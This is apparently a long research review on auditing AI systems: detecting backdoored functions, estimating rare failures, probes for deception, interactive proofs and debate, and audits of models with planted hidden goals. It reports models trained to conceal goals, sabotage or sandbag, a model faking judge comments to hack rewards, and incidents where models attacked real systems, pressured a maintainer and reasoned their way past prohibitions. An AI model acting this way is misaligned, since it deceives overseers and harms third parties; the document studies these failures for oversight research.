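Suppose the clean tree has 1,000 leaves and the altered tree differs from it on at most one input in a trillion. The trigger leads to a leaf in each tree, and the two leaves give different answers. If both leaves were fewer than 20 questions deep, at least one input in 275 billion would reach both, and the trees would differ too often. So at least one of the leaves is 20 or more questions deep. It is almost certainly in the altered tree, because a random trigger has less than a 0.1% chance of getting that deep in the clean one. The examiner can check for this without any samples by counting the questions on the suspicious input's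 path through the tree.

Christiano and colleagues call such a defence "mechanistic" because it uses the way the function reaches its answer. The obvious way to extend it to other programs, looking for steps that rarely happen on ordinary inputs, can miss a hidden trigger. They report a counterexample by Thomas Read, a logical formula that misbehaves on only one input even though every step looks routine. Every combination of inputs to each part of the formula occurs at least an eighth of the time. Rewriting the formula in a simpler equivalent form exposes the unusual step, but an examiner would have to know which rewriting to try.

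### Removing a fault without finding it

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) describe a defence that removes hidden behaviour without detecting it. They compare it to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see them.

One of their examples is a program that adds and subtracts but gets a random 15% of its inputs wrong. Suppose it handles numbers from 0 to 999,999 and starts again from 0 after the highest, as a car's mileage counter does. To add 3 and 4 safely, pick a random number, say 500,000, and do the following:

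1. Ask the program for 3 + 500,000, which is 500,003.
2. Ask for 4 − 500,000, which wraps around to 500,004.
3. Ask for the sum of those two answers, which wraps around to 7.

All three answers are right about 61% of the time. If we repeat this 101 times with new random numbers and take the most common result, that result will be wrong at most about 1% of the time. Someone who had corrupted the program's answer to "3 + 4" would gain nothing, because we almost never ask that question.

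Goldwasser and colleagues extend the idea to machine learning. Their defence needs only black-box access and works however maliciously someone built the model, provided that the model is accurate on average and the correct answers follow a simple pattern. If the correct answers are close to a linear or polynomial function of the input, the defence can clean the model's answer to one input at a time. For another class of functions, including those that depend on only a few of the input's bits, it can produce an entire clean model.

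Randomised smoothing, an older defence, averages a model's answers to slightly altered versions of the input. An attacker can defeat it by corrupting the model's answers to every input near the chosen one. The new defence instead queries the model on inputs that each look like an ordinary random draw, and the attacker can't corrupt the answers to many of those without ruining the model's accuracy.

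In this setting the attacker may choose the trigger, which Christiano and colleagues don't allow. But the defence guarantees only that answers are accurate on average and essentially the same whether or not someone tampered with the model, not that the answer to any particular input is correct.

Nobody knows how to do this for a coding assistant. It would require turning a request for a payment page into several random-looking requests whose answers combine into the right page, but secure code isn't a polynomial function of the request. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that such techniques could one day work on real models.

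### Hard cases without a saboteur

These results matter most to a company that gets its model from someone it doesn't trust. If the developer is honest, the worry is that training could produce a model that behaves well only while it detects signs of training. Christiano and colleagues study attackers partly as an analogy for this. They think ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything like the cryptographic construction in their proof, but they find it much more plausible that a trained model would be obscure in a looser sense.

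Very small models provide good evidence of that obscurity. The Alignment Research Center, whose staff also wrote the paper on the attacker's game, trained a collection of networks called *AlgZoo* on simple tasks such as finding the second-largest number in a list. Nobody tried to hide anything in them. For a network with 10 weights, the researchers could calculate from the weights that it makes about one error in 13,000, which agrees closely with its measured error rate. They more or less understand one with 32 weights but, despite substantial effort, don't fully understand one with 432.

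Some defences also lose their justification when there is no attacker. The examiner in the game learns what a normal function would do by training on samples of the suspicious one. If ordinary training produced a deceptive model the first time, training on that model's answers might produce another. The trigger would also be whatever happens to distinguish real use from training, rather than an input drawn at random.

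However, an honest developer can give the examiner the training data and the model's whole history. Christiano and colleagues point out that in their construction, a defender who knew how the attacker had made the altered function could easily find the trigger. They suggest that a training record might help in a similar way, but no one has yet proved that it does.

### Estimating rare failures from the weights

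An examiner who can't fully understand a model may still be able to use its internals to estimate how often it fails. Wu and Hilton (2024) tried this with small language models in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They asked how often a model would choose a particular word as its most likely next word, given random inputs from a precisely specified source. They studied words that were too rare as outputs for ordinary sampling to find.

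In importance sampling, a search looks for inputs that produce the word, then corrects for finding them more often than random sampling would. If the search finds an input 1,000 times as often, that input counts for a thousandth as much. Activation extrapolation uses the model's internal activity instead. One version runs the model on 1,000 inputs and splits each final internal state into a part that pushes towards the word and a remainder. It then combines each of the first parts with every remainder, which gives a million artificial states. Some of these may produce the word even if none of the 1,000 inputs did.

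Both methods beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did better than extrapolation. But Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that the estimates in this comparison were adjusted using the true probabilities, which an examiner wouldn't have. They also note that importance sampling often finds no suitable input for the rarest words and then gives an estimate of zero. Extrapolation tends to overestimate because it treats the two parts of each state as independent when they may not be.

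Parulekar and Liu's own method estimates the probability of a rare event in stages. For example, it could split a one-in-a-million event into six successive steps, each with a one-in-ten chance. When overestimates and underestimates counted equally, the method was more accurate than extrapolation in models with one and four layers, and the two nearly tied in models with two layers. When underestimates counted much more heavily, extrapolation could do better because it tended to overestimate. An examiner deciding whether to release a dangerous system might reasonably prefer extrapolation for that reason.

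The Alignment Research Center's later work tries to avoid running the model. In a very simple case, a single ReLU unit whose input follows a standard normal distribution, the average output is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399, which can be calculated without any tests. An estimate from 10,000 random inputs would typically be off by about 0.006.

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues extend this kind of calculation to whole networks in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026). They describe the inputs by their averages, how much each varies and how they vary together, then calculate how each layer changes that description. For more accuracy, they also track how far the distribution departs from a bell curve. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the method was sometimes over 100 times more efficient than sampling.

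It did especially well on rare events. Using about as much computing as 5,695 random tests, it estimated probabilities near 1 in 570,000 with an error below 30%. That many random tests would miss such an event entirely 99% of the time, and the rule of three would then give an upper limit of about 1 in 1,900 on its probability.

However, these networks were untrained, with random weights. The advantage also shrank with depth, and with eight hidden layers the most detailed version did worse than sampling. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that training can make very specific departures from the bell curve important, and the method doesn't track those. The researchers hope to solve this by updating, after each training step, a record of what to track. They expect that good estimates for the most advanced models would let them catch a deceptive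 model during training, even if it behaved well on every training input.

That is still far away. They would regard just matching the accuracy of random sampling with the same amount of computing as a major breakthrough for the 432-weight network in AlgZoo, and the coding assistant has billions of weights. An examiner would also need a mathematical description of the requests customers send and of what counts as a flaw, which brings back the problem of writing a specification.

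### A lie detector needs known lies

An examiner can use probes without understanding the whole model. Most probes are simple classifiers that learn from examples what to look for in the model's internal activity. Casper and colleagues cite work suggesting that language models represent space, time and something like truth in ways that probes can detect.

They give the example of a model that might tell users what they want to hear. If no classifier could tell from the model's internal activity whether a user had said they were conservative or liberal, the model presumably couldn't adjust its answers to the user's politics. That would be stronger evidence than any number of balanced answers. But even if every classifier the examiner tries fails, a better one might succeed. And a classifier's success wouldn't show that the model panders, since the model may register a user's politics without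 letting them affect its answers.

This probe is at least easy to check, because the examiner knows what each user said. To check a probe for deception, the examiner has to know which of the model's statements were deceptive, and a false statement may be an honest mistake. Examiners need such a probe largely because they can't reliably tell deception from honest mistakes.

Examiners can create examples of deception by telling a model to lie, or by training one to hide something. Suppose a probe then separates 1,000 instructed lies from 1,000 honest answers without error. It may be detecting an intention to deceive, or only signs that the model was told to lie. Both explanations fit all 2,000 examples, but they imply different results for an assistant that inserts a flaw for its own reasons, without being told to lie. The examiner has no confirmed examples of that case, so can't measure how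 often the probe would miss it.

Even a probe that works equally well everywhere can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose it catches 99% of deceptive answers and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones, and one answer in 10,000 is deceptive. Out of a million answers, it will flag 99 deceptive ones and 9,999 honest ones. The examiner could probably tolerate this if someone can investigate each alarm. An unnoticed drop in the share of deceptive answers it catches would be worse, because the system would appear to be deceiving less often.

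Testing a probe on several kinds of deception, including at least one left out of its training, is a better check than testing it on more examples of the same kind. An examiner can also suppress the activity the probe detects and see whether the behaviour changes, since a model may not be acting on what a probe can read. In Santos-Grueiro's experiments, the insecure code sometimes went away while the clue stayed detectable.

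## Can a system prove its good behaviour to a weaker examiner?

An examiner who studies a model's internals has to do most of the work, and the model may be too large to understand. The examiner could instead shift that work to the system by requiring it to prove its claims. In an interactive proof, an examiner with little computing power can check the claims of a far more powerful prover (the party making the claim), even if the prover is completely untrustworthy.

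Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced interactive proofs in 1985. *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) compares an ordinary written proof to a book, which a reader can check but can't question. An interactive proof lets the examiner ask questions and choose them at random.

### Catching a liar with coin tosses

Take two networks of four computers, each with three cables. In network A, computer 1 has a cable to each of the others. In network B, the cables form a chain from 1 to 2 to 3 to 4. The prover claims that the networks really differ, meaning that no renumbering of the computers turns one into the other. The examiner tests this claim as follows:

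1. Toss a coin in secret to choose A or B.
2. Renumber the computers in that network at random and show the prover the result.
3. Ask which network it came from.

If the result has cables 3–1, 3–2 and 3–4, the prover can answer "A", because one computer has all three cables. But if the two networks had been the same apart from their numbering, the result would have been equally likely to come from either, and the prover would have had to guess. A prover making a false claim therefore passes each round with probability one half, and passes twenty rounds about once in a million tries. With large networks, telling them apart can be much harder than shuffling the numbers, but only the prover has to tell them apart.

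Interactive proofs are complete, meaning that an honest prover can convince the examiner of a true claim. They are also sound, meaning that a false claim has only a small probability of being accepted. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) stresses that soundness holds even if the prover has unlimited computing power and access to the examiner's procedure. Evaluation awareness therefore doesn't help a model get a false claim accepted, because the model can't predict the examiner's coin tosses.

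### A million inputs in twenty rounds

An interactive proof can get around the million-input argument, provided the examiner has a formula for what the system does. The method is the sum-check protocol, and *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (2024) gives a computer-checked proof of its correctness.

Suppose the coding assistant's behaviour depends on two yes-or-no switches. Switch x is 1 if the code belongs to a particular bank, and y is 1 if nobody will review it. The assistant inserts a flaw only when both are 1, so the formula x × y gives 1 for a flaw and 0 otherwise. The sum of x × y over all four settings is 1. A dishonest prover claims the sum is 0, meaning no setting produces a flaw. All arithmetic wraps around at 101, so 101 counts as 0, 102 as 1, and so on.

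1. The examiner asks for the total over both values of y, as a formula in x. The true formula is x, but its values at x = 0 and x = 1 add up to 1, which would contradict the claim. The prover has to send a false formula, such as 0.
2. The examiner picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 57, and substitutes it for x. The prover is now committed to a total of 0, but the true total is 57.
3. The examiner asks for a formula in y, with x fixed at 57. The true formula is 57y, which would again expose the lie, so the prover sends 0 again.
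4. The examiner picks a random value for y, say 23, and works out x × y. This is 57 × 23 = 1,311, which wraps around to 99. The prover's formula gives 0, so the examiner rejects the claim.

The formula has a value at 57 even though a yes-or-no switch can't be set to 57. The true and false formulas are both straight lines, and two different lines agree at one point at most. Each random number therefore has at most a 1 in 101 chance of letting the lie go undetected, for a total of at most about 2% over both rounds.

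Twenty switches have more than a million possible settings, but the protocol takes twenty rounds and the examiner evaluates the original formula only once. If the arithmetic wraps around at a prime near a billion and no switch appears in the formula as a square or higher power, the examiner accepts a false claim about 20 times in a billion. An examiner with only black-box access couldn't complete the last step, because nobody can send the assistant a request with a switch set to 57.

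*State of the Art Report* (2023), a survey of verified computation, recounts how Adi Shamir showed the reach of such methods in 1992 by proving that IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which a prover can interactively prove a "yes" to an examiner with limited time. PSPACE is the class of questions that a computer can settle with limited memory, however long it takes. Both limits grow polynomially with the length of the question. Shamir's theorem says that the two classes are the same, and they include the question of whether a given neural network avoids a forbidden output on every possible input. Every true claim that a network does so has an interactive proof, but no known type of short written proof works for all such claims.

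However, the prover may have too much to compute. In the sum-check protocol, an honest prover has to add up the formula's values over all the settings, which is easy for a million settings but impossible for the 10<sup>80</sup> possible twenty-word requests.

### Proving that a model is nearly as good as possible

A company that pays a supplier to train a model can measure the model's error rate on a random sample. If the rate is 15%, the supplier may have done a poor job, or the data may be so noisy that no model could do better. *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues, 2020) studies how a supplier could prove that its model is nearly as accurate as the best in some class. Proving that it ran the training program as promised wouldn't be enough, because the data may have been bad or training may have got stuck at a poor solution.

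The threshold systems, which output 1 for numbers above their threshold and 0 otherwise, are a simple case. Suppose 15% of the examples are low numbers with the correct label 1, and another 15% are high numbers with the correct label 0. A system that gets even one of these low numbers right must have a threshold below all of the high numbers, so it gets all of the high numbers wrong. Every threshold system is therefore wrong at least 15% of the time, and the supplier's model is as good as any. The supplier only has to say where the two groups lie, and the examiner can confirm their sizes with a small sample.

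For models that combine d such thresholds, learning takes a number of examples proportional to d, while checking takes a number roughly proportional to the square root of d. If d is 10,000, checking needs about a hundredth of the data. The guarantee is also weaker, since it allows about twice the lowest possible error rate. For another broad class of functions, the supplier has to choose its own inputs to learn, but the examiner needs only random examples. The examiner asks the supplier for many labels and includes some it already knows, to catch a supplier that lies. Goldwasser and colleagues also construct a class for which checking takes about as many examples as learning, so interaction doesn't always save data.

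These proofs certify an average over one source of examples. If the company accepts an error rate one percentage point above the best possible, a model can pass with a valid proof even if it fails whenever it sees a particular trigger, as long as the trigger is rare. A trigger present in one request in 100,000 would be rare enough, and the company would still not know about it.

### Proving one answer at a time

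Amit and colleagues train models to prove each answer separately. Their example is the greatest common divisor of two numbers, the largest number that divides both. For 30 and 42, a model might answer 6 and add the proof 3 × 30 − 2 × 42 = 6. The examiner, a short program, checks that the equation is right and that 6 divides both numbers. Because of the equation, any number that divides both 30 and 42 must also divide 6, so no common divisor can be larger.

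They trained small language models with 6.3 million parameters on pairs of numbers up to 10,000:

| Training | Correct answers | Answers with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Examples of valid proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, then rewards for proofs that pass | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Examples that include intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

The model in the first row is wrong least often, but a user can't tell which answers are wrong. The model in the last row fails to prove 4% of its answers, and most of those are correct, but no wrong answer can pass the check.

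Amit and colleagues had to write a checker for this one task and train a model specially for it. Training with rewards alone was also slow. In one case it took four million steps to raise the share of proven answers from 40% to 79.3%, whereas the model in the last row needed 100,000. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) explores training the checker as well, which avoids writing it by hand. But a trained checker may have gaps that a prover could learn to exploit.

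The coding assistant could prove that every database query in a program treats the customer's text as data, much as Claude proved that programs don't crash. It can't prove in this way that a program serves the customers well, because nobody has written a checker for that.

### Two systems and one judge

When nobody can state a claim formally, a person has to judge it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that the classical theory assumes the examiner carries out every check exactly, while people make mistakes. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a weaker judge picks the winner. The debate is meant to leave the judge with a question simple enough to get right.

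*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a large change to a program. One AI writes the change and the other claims that a particular function returns the wrong value. They trace the dispute to a library, then to whether the live system uses the version that the documentation describes. The judge can look that up without understanding the rest of the code.

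*AI safety via debate* proves that with perfect play and a fast judge, debate can answer any question in PSPACE. A judge who reads only one side's written argument is limited to questions in NP, where a "yes" has a proof that is quick to check. But perfect play may require unlimited computing power, which real debaters don't have.

### When neither side can find the flaw

A dishonest debater can exploit this limit. Suppose it claims that a number with hundreds of digits is prime, although the number is the product of two large primes. A fast test shows that the number isn't prime, so both debaters know the claim is false. The dishonest debater divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. To win, the honest debater has to say which range does, but finding the factors of such a number is far harder than showing that they exist. If the honest debater picks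 a range at random, it will probably be wrong.

This is an obfuscated argument: both sides know it contains a flaw, but neither can find it. Such arguments also came up in debates between people about physics problems, where the judge couldn't easily distinguish them from long, honest arguments. The problem resembles the million-input argument, since almost every step the judge could check is correct.

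*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the debaters may not be able to write out the whole argument for the judge to check, because the version a person can follow may be far too long, even when the AI's own reasoning is short.

Prover-estimator debate, proposed by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, changes what the honest side has to do. The prover splits its claim into smaller ones, and the estimator states how likely each is to be true. The prover then picks one of the smaller claims and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low. The process repeats on that claim until the debate reaches one the judge can decide directly. The prover gains only if the estimator's probability was wrong in the direction the prover named.

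Suppose one of the prover's ten smaller claims is false, but neither the prover nor the estimator knows which. The estimator gives each claim a 10% chance of being false. The claim the prover picks is probably true, in which case the estimate was off by only 0.1. If the prover splits that claim in the same way, the next error is about 0.01, so the prover gains little from a flaw it can't find.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can, on average, match any dishonest prover without using vastly more computing power. In July 2026, they corrected an error in the main theorem by redefining stability, one of their assumptions. The computation the estimator needs still grows very fast with the number of claims in each split. One factor in the formula is 64 for two claims and about a billion for ten.

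For an honest prover to win, the theorem requires that it can answer every smaller claim and that its argument is stable. An argument has stability ρ if the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong when each smaller claim has at most an ε chance of being wrong. For example, suppose two-thirds of all studies find that a drug works, and the claim is that most studies do. The argument for this claim has a ρ of 4 however many studies there are, because at least a quarter of the favourable findings would have to be wrong to overturn it.

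The claim "no input produces a flaw" is much less stable, because one bad input makes it false. If the prover keeps splitting the inputs in half, ρ is 2 at each split, and reducing a million inputs to one takes twenty splits. The number of debates needed to get a useful training signal grows like ρ raised to the number of splits, which here is about a million, no better than checking every input.

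The protocol rejects an honest prover's arguments when they are all unstable, so it favours soundness over completeness. But its guarantee is an average over questions from a given source, so it could still accept a prover's false answer to a rare question. The guarantee also assumes that the judge is right at the last step.

### What happens with real judges

People don't always judge well, even after hearing both sides. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 people. Each person chose between a true and a false statement about a little-known topic in science or technology, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The share of correct choices rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI system argued for one side instead, the share didn't improve.

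By design, about half the participants started with a mistaken view of the topic, and random guessing would also have been right 50% of the time. In the best version, where groups of judges cast weighted votes, 65.3% of the decisions were correct. Debate clearly helped, and the result is useful evidence, but it is far from a proof.

Each repetition of an interactive proof halves the risk of error because the coin tosses are independent. Repeating a debate doesn't reduce the risk in this way if the judges keep falling for the same kind of argument.

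With AI judges, the results depended on the model. After debates, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop may have been chance. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) may explain such differences. In its experiments, one model proposed solutions to coding and logic problems, another criticised them, and a weaker model judged whether they were right. Adding the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five combinations of models and made no difference in the other two. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the criticism instead of just summarising it. This finding is tentative because it rests on only five combinations.

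The weakest judges may do better if the two systems cooperate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), these judges did 6.3 points better on average when the systems worked through their disagreement step by step than after a debate. Stronger judges did about 3 points worse when the systems cooperated.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used debate to train a model on mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge, for example by adding comments made to look like the judge's. Adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer. The model's best accuracy was 74.7% with the critic, compared with 72.6% without one and 77.3% when a program checked the answers against the correct ones. But debate worked only because the researchers limited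 the length of the critic's comments. In early trials without a limit, the critic won almost every time by writing at length, whether or not the solution was right.

### From one answer to a policy

A debate about a piece of code may show that the code is secure, but it doesn't show how the assistant will write the next piece. If the company demands a new proof each time and rejects any code without one, it doesn't need to know the assistant's policy. But this works only for rules that a program can check or people can judge reliably.

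A sum-check proof could cover every input, but the examiner would need a formula for the policy and another for what counts as a flaw. Even then, the proof would support only the claim about the system's behaviour, not the claim about its goals.

The company could hold a debate on whether the assistant really wants to protect its customers, but that dispute might never come down to a fact the judge can look up, such as the version of a software library. The debaters' own aims would also be hard to know. In what they call a relatively mild test, Kenton and colleagues told some models to give wrong answers on purpose, and training soon made the models ignore the instruction, apparently because correct answers won more often. An assistant that behaved well only to get deployed would also have strong reason to win its debates honestly until then.

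## What have audits of current AI models been able to establish?

Researchers can test how well an audit works by training a model to misbehave in a particular way, then asking examiners to find the misbehaviour without telling them what it is. Since 2025, examiners in such tests have caught models that sabotaged their work openly, but have often missed faults in models trained to deny them. In 2026, Anthropic found serious misbehaviour that nobody had planted and that its audits before release had given no warning of.

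### Four teams look for a planted goal

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a language model to do whatever reward models score highly. A reward model is a program that grades a model's answers during training. The researchers supplied a list of supposed biases in reward models for the language model to exploit. *Diff Mining* (2026) gives examples from the list, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, even when it makes no sense, and a dislike of certain Kotlin code. Marks and colleagues also trained the model to conceal its goal.

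Four teams examined the model without knowing its goal, and three of them found it. Those three could inspect the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send requests and read the answers. This is consistent with the case for white-box access, but the training data, some of which described the biases, may have helped as much as the weights did, and four teams are too few to tell. AI agents have since attempted the same audit. They found the goal 13% of the time when working alone and 42% when many of them pooled their findings.

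Unusually, this audit tested a claim about a model's goal. By guessing what the model is trying to achieve, an examiner can connect behaviors that look unrelated, such as putting chocolate in a soup and writing odd Kotlin code, and predict what the model will do in other languages and recipes. The teams could learn whether their guesses were right because Marks and colleagues already knew the goal.

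Asking the model is a poor substitute for this kind of work. *Did you lie?* (2026) put 22 yes-or-no questions to Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which had no planted goal. The model gave false confessions in answer to four of them, including one that it had a hidden objective.

### Fifty-six models with something to hide

Testing auditing methods on one model can't show which of them work in general. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some of these, such as flattery, appear in most conversations. Others appear only in certain situations. For example, some models give researchers from Anthropic nothing but praise and treat everyone else normally. Half the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. The researchers then used one of two methods to train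 each model not to confess its behaviour.

The examiner was an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, which questioned each model at length and then made ten guesses. It succeeded if any of the ten was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran this 16 times for every model with every tool. These are some of the results:

| What the agent could use besides ordinary conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
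| Reports from Petri, a program that stages test conversations | 30.9% |
| Changes to internal activity meant to make the model honest | 22.3% |
| Many prepared openings for the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Many prompts that make the model write the user's side | 53.2% |
| Many fragments of text for the model to continue | 58.0% |

In the three best methods, a second AI model writes a large and varied set of prompts. When the agent had to write the prompts itself, it did no better than with ordinary conversation. In two-thirds of the runs where the agent could ask the model to continue a text, it never did. The prepared fragments worked best on models that had learned from documents, with a success rate above 80%.

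Tools that read or alter internal activity helped less. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the group of models that was easiest to audit, but slightly lowered it on models trained more strongly not to confess. The honesty tool made models report faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating them.

I don't think this is evidence against white-box access, because the agents often failed to use what the tools gave them. For example, some models cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only fits the known tests. One tool detected internal activity related to the input and output formats of programming contests, a good clue, but agents kept asking general questions about puzzles.

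The agent's success also varied with the behaviour. Using conversation alone, it found a strong concern for animals in 60 of 64 runs, but a habit of giving in to users who are wrong in only 17. With Petri's reports, it found the concern for animals less often, in 37 runs, and the habit of giving in more often, in 41, so a tool can help an agent find one fault while distracting it from another.

Like the coding assistant that inserts flaws only for one bank, the models that flatter Anthropic researchers show their hidden behavior only with certain users. Talking with the models rarely exposed the flattery. Having the model write the user's side of the conversation exposed it in 29 of 32 runs, at least when the model had received the weaker kind of training against confessing. The model invented users who worked at Anthropic, presumably because its training had included many of them, and the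 auditing agent then checked how the model treated such people. An examiner can find a trigger this way without guessing it, if training has left such a trace in what the model writes.

Success rates depended heavily on how a model was trained. Across all the tools, they averaged 51.3% on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, where no tool beat plain conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

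A company can't treat these figures as the chance that a real audit will find a fault. The agent was told that every model had something to find. All 56 had been trained to have a hidden behaviour, so the experiment can't show how often the agent would report one in a model without any. Some of the models may also not have learned the behaviour. Before testing a new detection method, *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 AuditBench models built on a smaller base model, Qwen3-14B. Only seven clearly showed the intended behaviour, and the method then worked on all seven.

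### Three saboteurs and two innocent models

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data, and also included two harmless versions. Anthropic's automated tool staged about 2,100 test conversations, as it would before a release, and a researcher had two hours to study the results. The researcher correctly identified all five models as saboteurs or harmless.

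Coin tosses would get all five models right about 3% of the time. But the researcher found clear acts of sabotage by three of them, which is much stronger evidence than the score.

The automated tool flagged only one of the three saboteurs by itself. It had recorded damning conversations with the other two, but averaging over thousands of transcripts hid their effect. The harmless versions also behaved erratically at times, which made the averages even less useful. A few very bad conversations can be more informative than the average, which matters for any developer that reports average scores.

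In one recorded conversation, an employee pressed a saboteur to release another AI model without permission, and the saboteur refused. Its written reasoning mentioned a hidden goal of sabotaging Anthropic and the possibility that the request was a test, in which case refusing would build trust and give it more freedom later. An examiner who saw only the refusal would have counted it as a pass.

Treutlein and colleagues didn't train the saboteurs to hide their aims or recognise tests, and they claim only that the audit can catch open sabotage. Models that underperform on purpose have been harder to audit. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Sheshadri and colleagues report that one team examined ten models and that black-box access wasn't enough to identify which ones were doing this. They say that a game with ten models and one team provides no "quantitative guarantees". Several techniques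 looked promising only after the game, when the answers were known.

### What planted goals can tell us about natural ones

Goals that arise in ordinary training may be harder to find than planted ones. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that brief extra training changes a small, readable part of a model, whereas a fault that developed throughout training may be more diffuse. But such goals may also be easier to find, because researchers trained the AuditBench models to deny their behaviour, and a developer has no reason to do that to a commercial model. Nobody knows which test models, if any, are a good guide to how hard these goals are to find.

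A more basic problem is that researchers can plant only the faults they think of. If an examiner finds flattery that was planted in a model, we learn that the method works on flattery and perhaps on similar faults, but not how often it would find faults that nobody has imagined.

Audit failures are easier to interpret. If an audit usually misses a simple planted fault, there is little reason to trust it when it finds nothing wrong with a model whose faults are unknown.

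### Models that were told they were in a simulation

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real computer systems during tests of their hacking skill. Each model had a fictional scenario and a hidden piece of data to retrieve. The instructions said that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. Anthropic studied three of the incidents in depth:

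- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. It repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation.
- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target.
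- An internal research model checked whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was on a complete replica. When it eventually realised its mistake, it stopped.

In July, Anthropic explained that the models treated the real systems as part of the exercise. By September, it thought the models' reasoning had been biased towards that conclusion, despite considerable evidence against it. It also wrote that it shouldn't have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said they were.

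To test how much the perceived setting mattered, the researchers restarted the models from points in the original transcripts and altered the evidence about that setting. Stronger signs that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm but barely changed its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 attacked significantly less often when there were clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The research model usually carried on in the replays, so it may have stopped the first time by chance.

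The researchers also showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the same computer outputs one at a time, without the rest of the task. These copies were much more likely to take the outputs as signs of a real system. Mythos 5 could evidently interpret the evidence, but did so less well when it had a task to finish.

### A model that was told its target was real

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had a similar incident in July. It had given Mythos 5 internet access on purpose and, as Anthropic had for its tests, turned off the safeguards that normally block hacking. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the person who runs the project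 into accepting it. According to AISI's incident report, AISI found out when its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) says that no real-world harm resulted.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), AISI researchers then replayed the incident with simulated tools, so that the model couldn't affect anyone. They started from the moment when Mythos 5 was about to submit the code. On long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers added up to 16 clarifications to this summary, all suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test, or that the model was on the real internet. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the situation.

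With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. But when it continued the task, it attacked as often as before. With all 16 clarifications, it attacked in all 25 runs, so we can be 95% confident that it attacks at least about 88% of the time in that situation.

The researchers also tried adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and the model then attacked in 3 of 25 runs. The direct prohibition prevented most attacks, which 16 facts about the target had failed to do. This suggests to me that Mythos 5 was responding much more to what its instructions allowed than to who would be hurt. Even so, a company would not be happy with an assistant that ignores a direct prohibition this often.

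An examiner who had only asked Mythos 5 about the attack would have been reassured. The same was true, to a lesser degree, of five of the six other models in the main comparison, which often attacked in situations where they said this would harm a real person. The sixth, Opus 5.5, never attacked. The size of the gap between what the models said and what they did depended on the wording, and for three of those five models it mostly disappeared when the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real.

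One objection is that the replay was a simulation, so a model that ignored the clarifications because it thought its surroundings were fake would have been right. But Mythos 5 had reached the same conclusion in July, when it was wrong, and its reasons were poor. When researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, 90% of its answers treated a file of notes for AI coding assistants as a sign of a simulated person, although many human programmers keep such files. In 12% of its answers, it cited the year, 2026, as evidence, although Anthropic had released the model in June of that year.

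Järviniemi and colleagues collected 15 kinds of invalid reasoning from the model, and all of them supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated and the attack could therefore go ahead. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training has favoured models whose conclusions let them finish the task. They acknowledge that their evidence for this cause is indirect, because they don't know how Anthropic trained the model.

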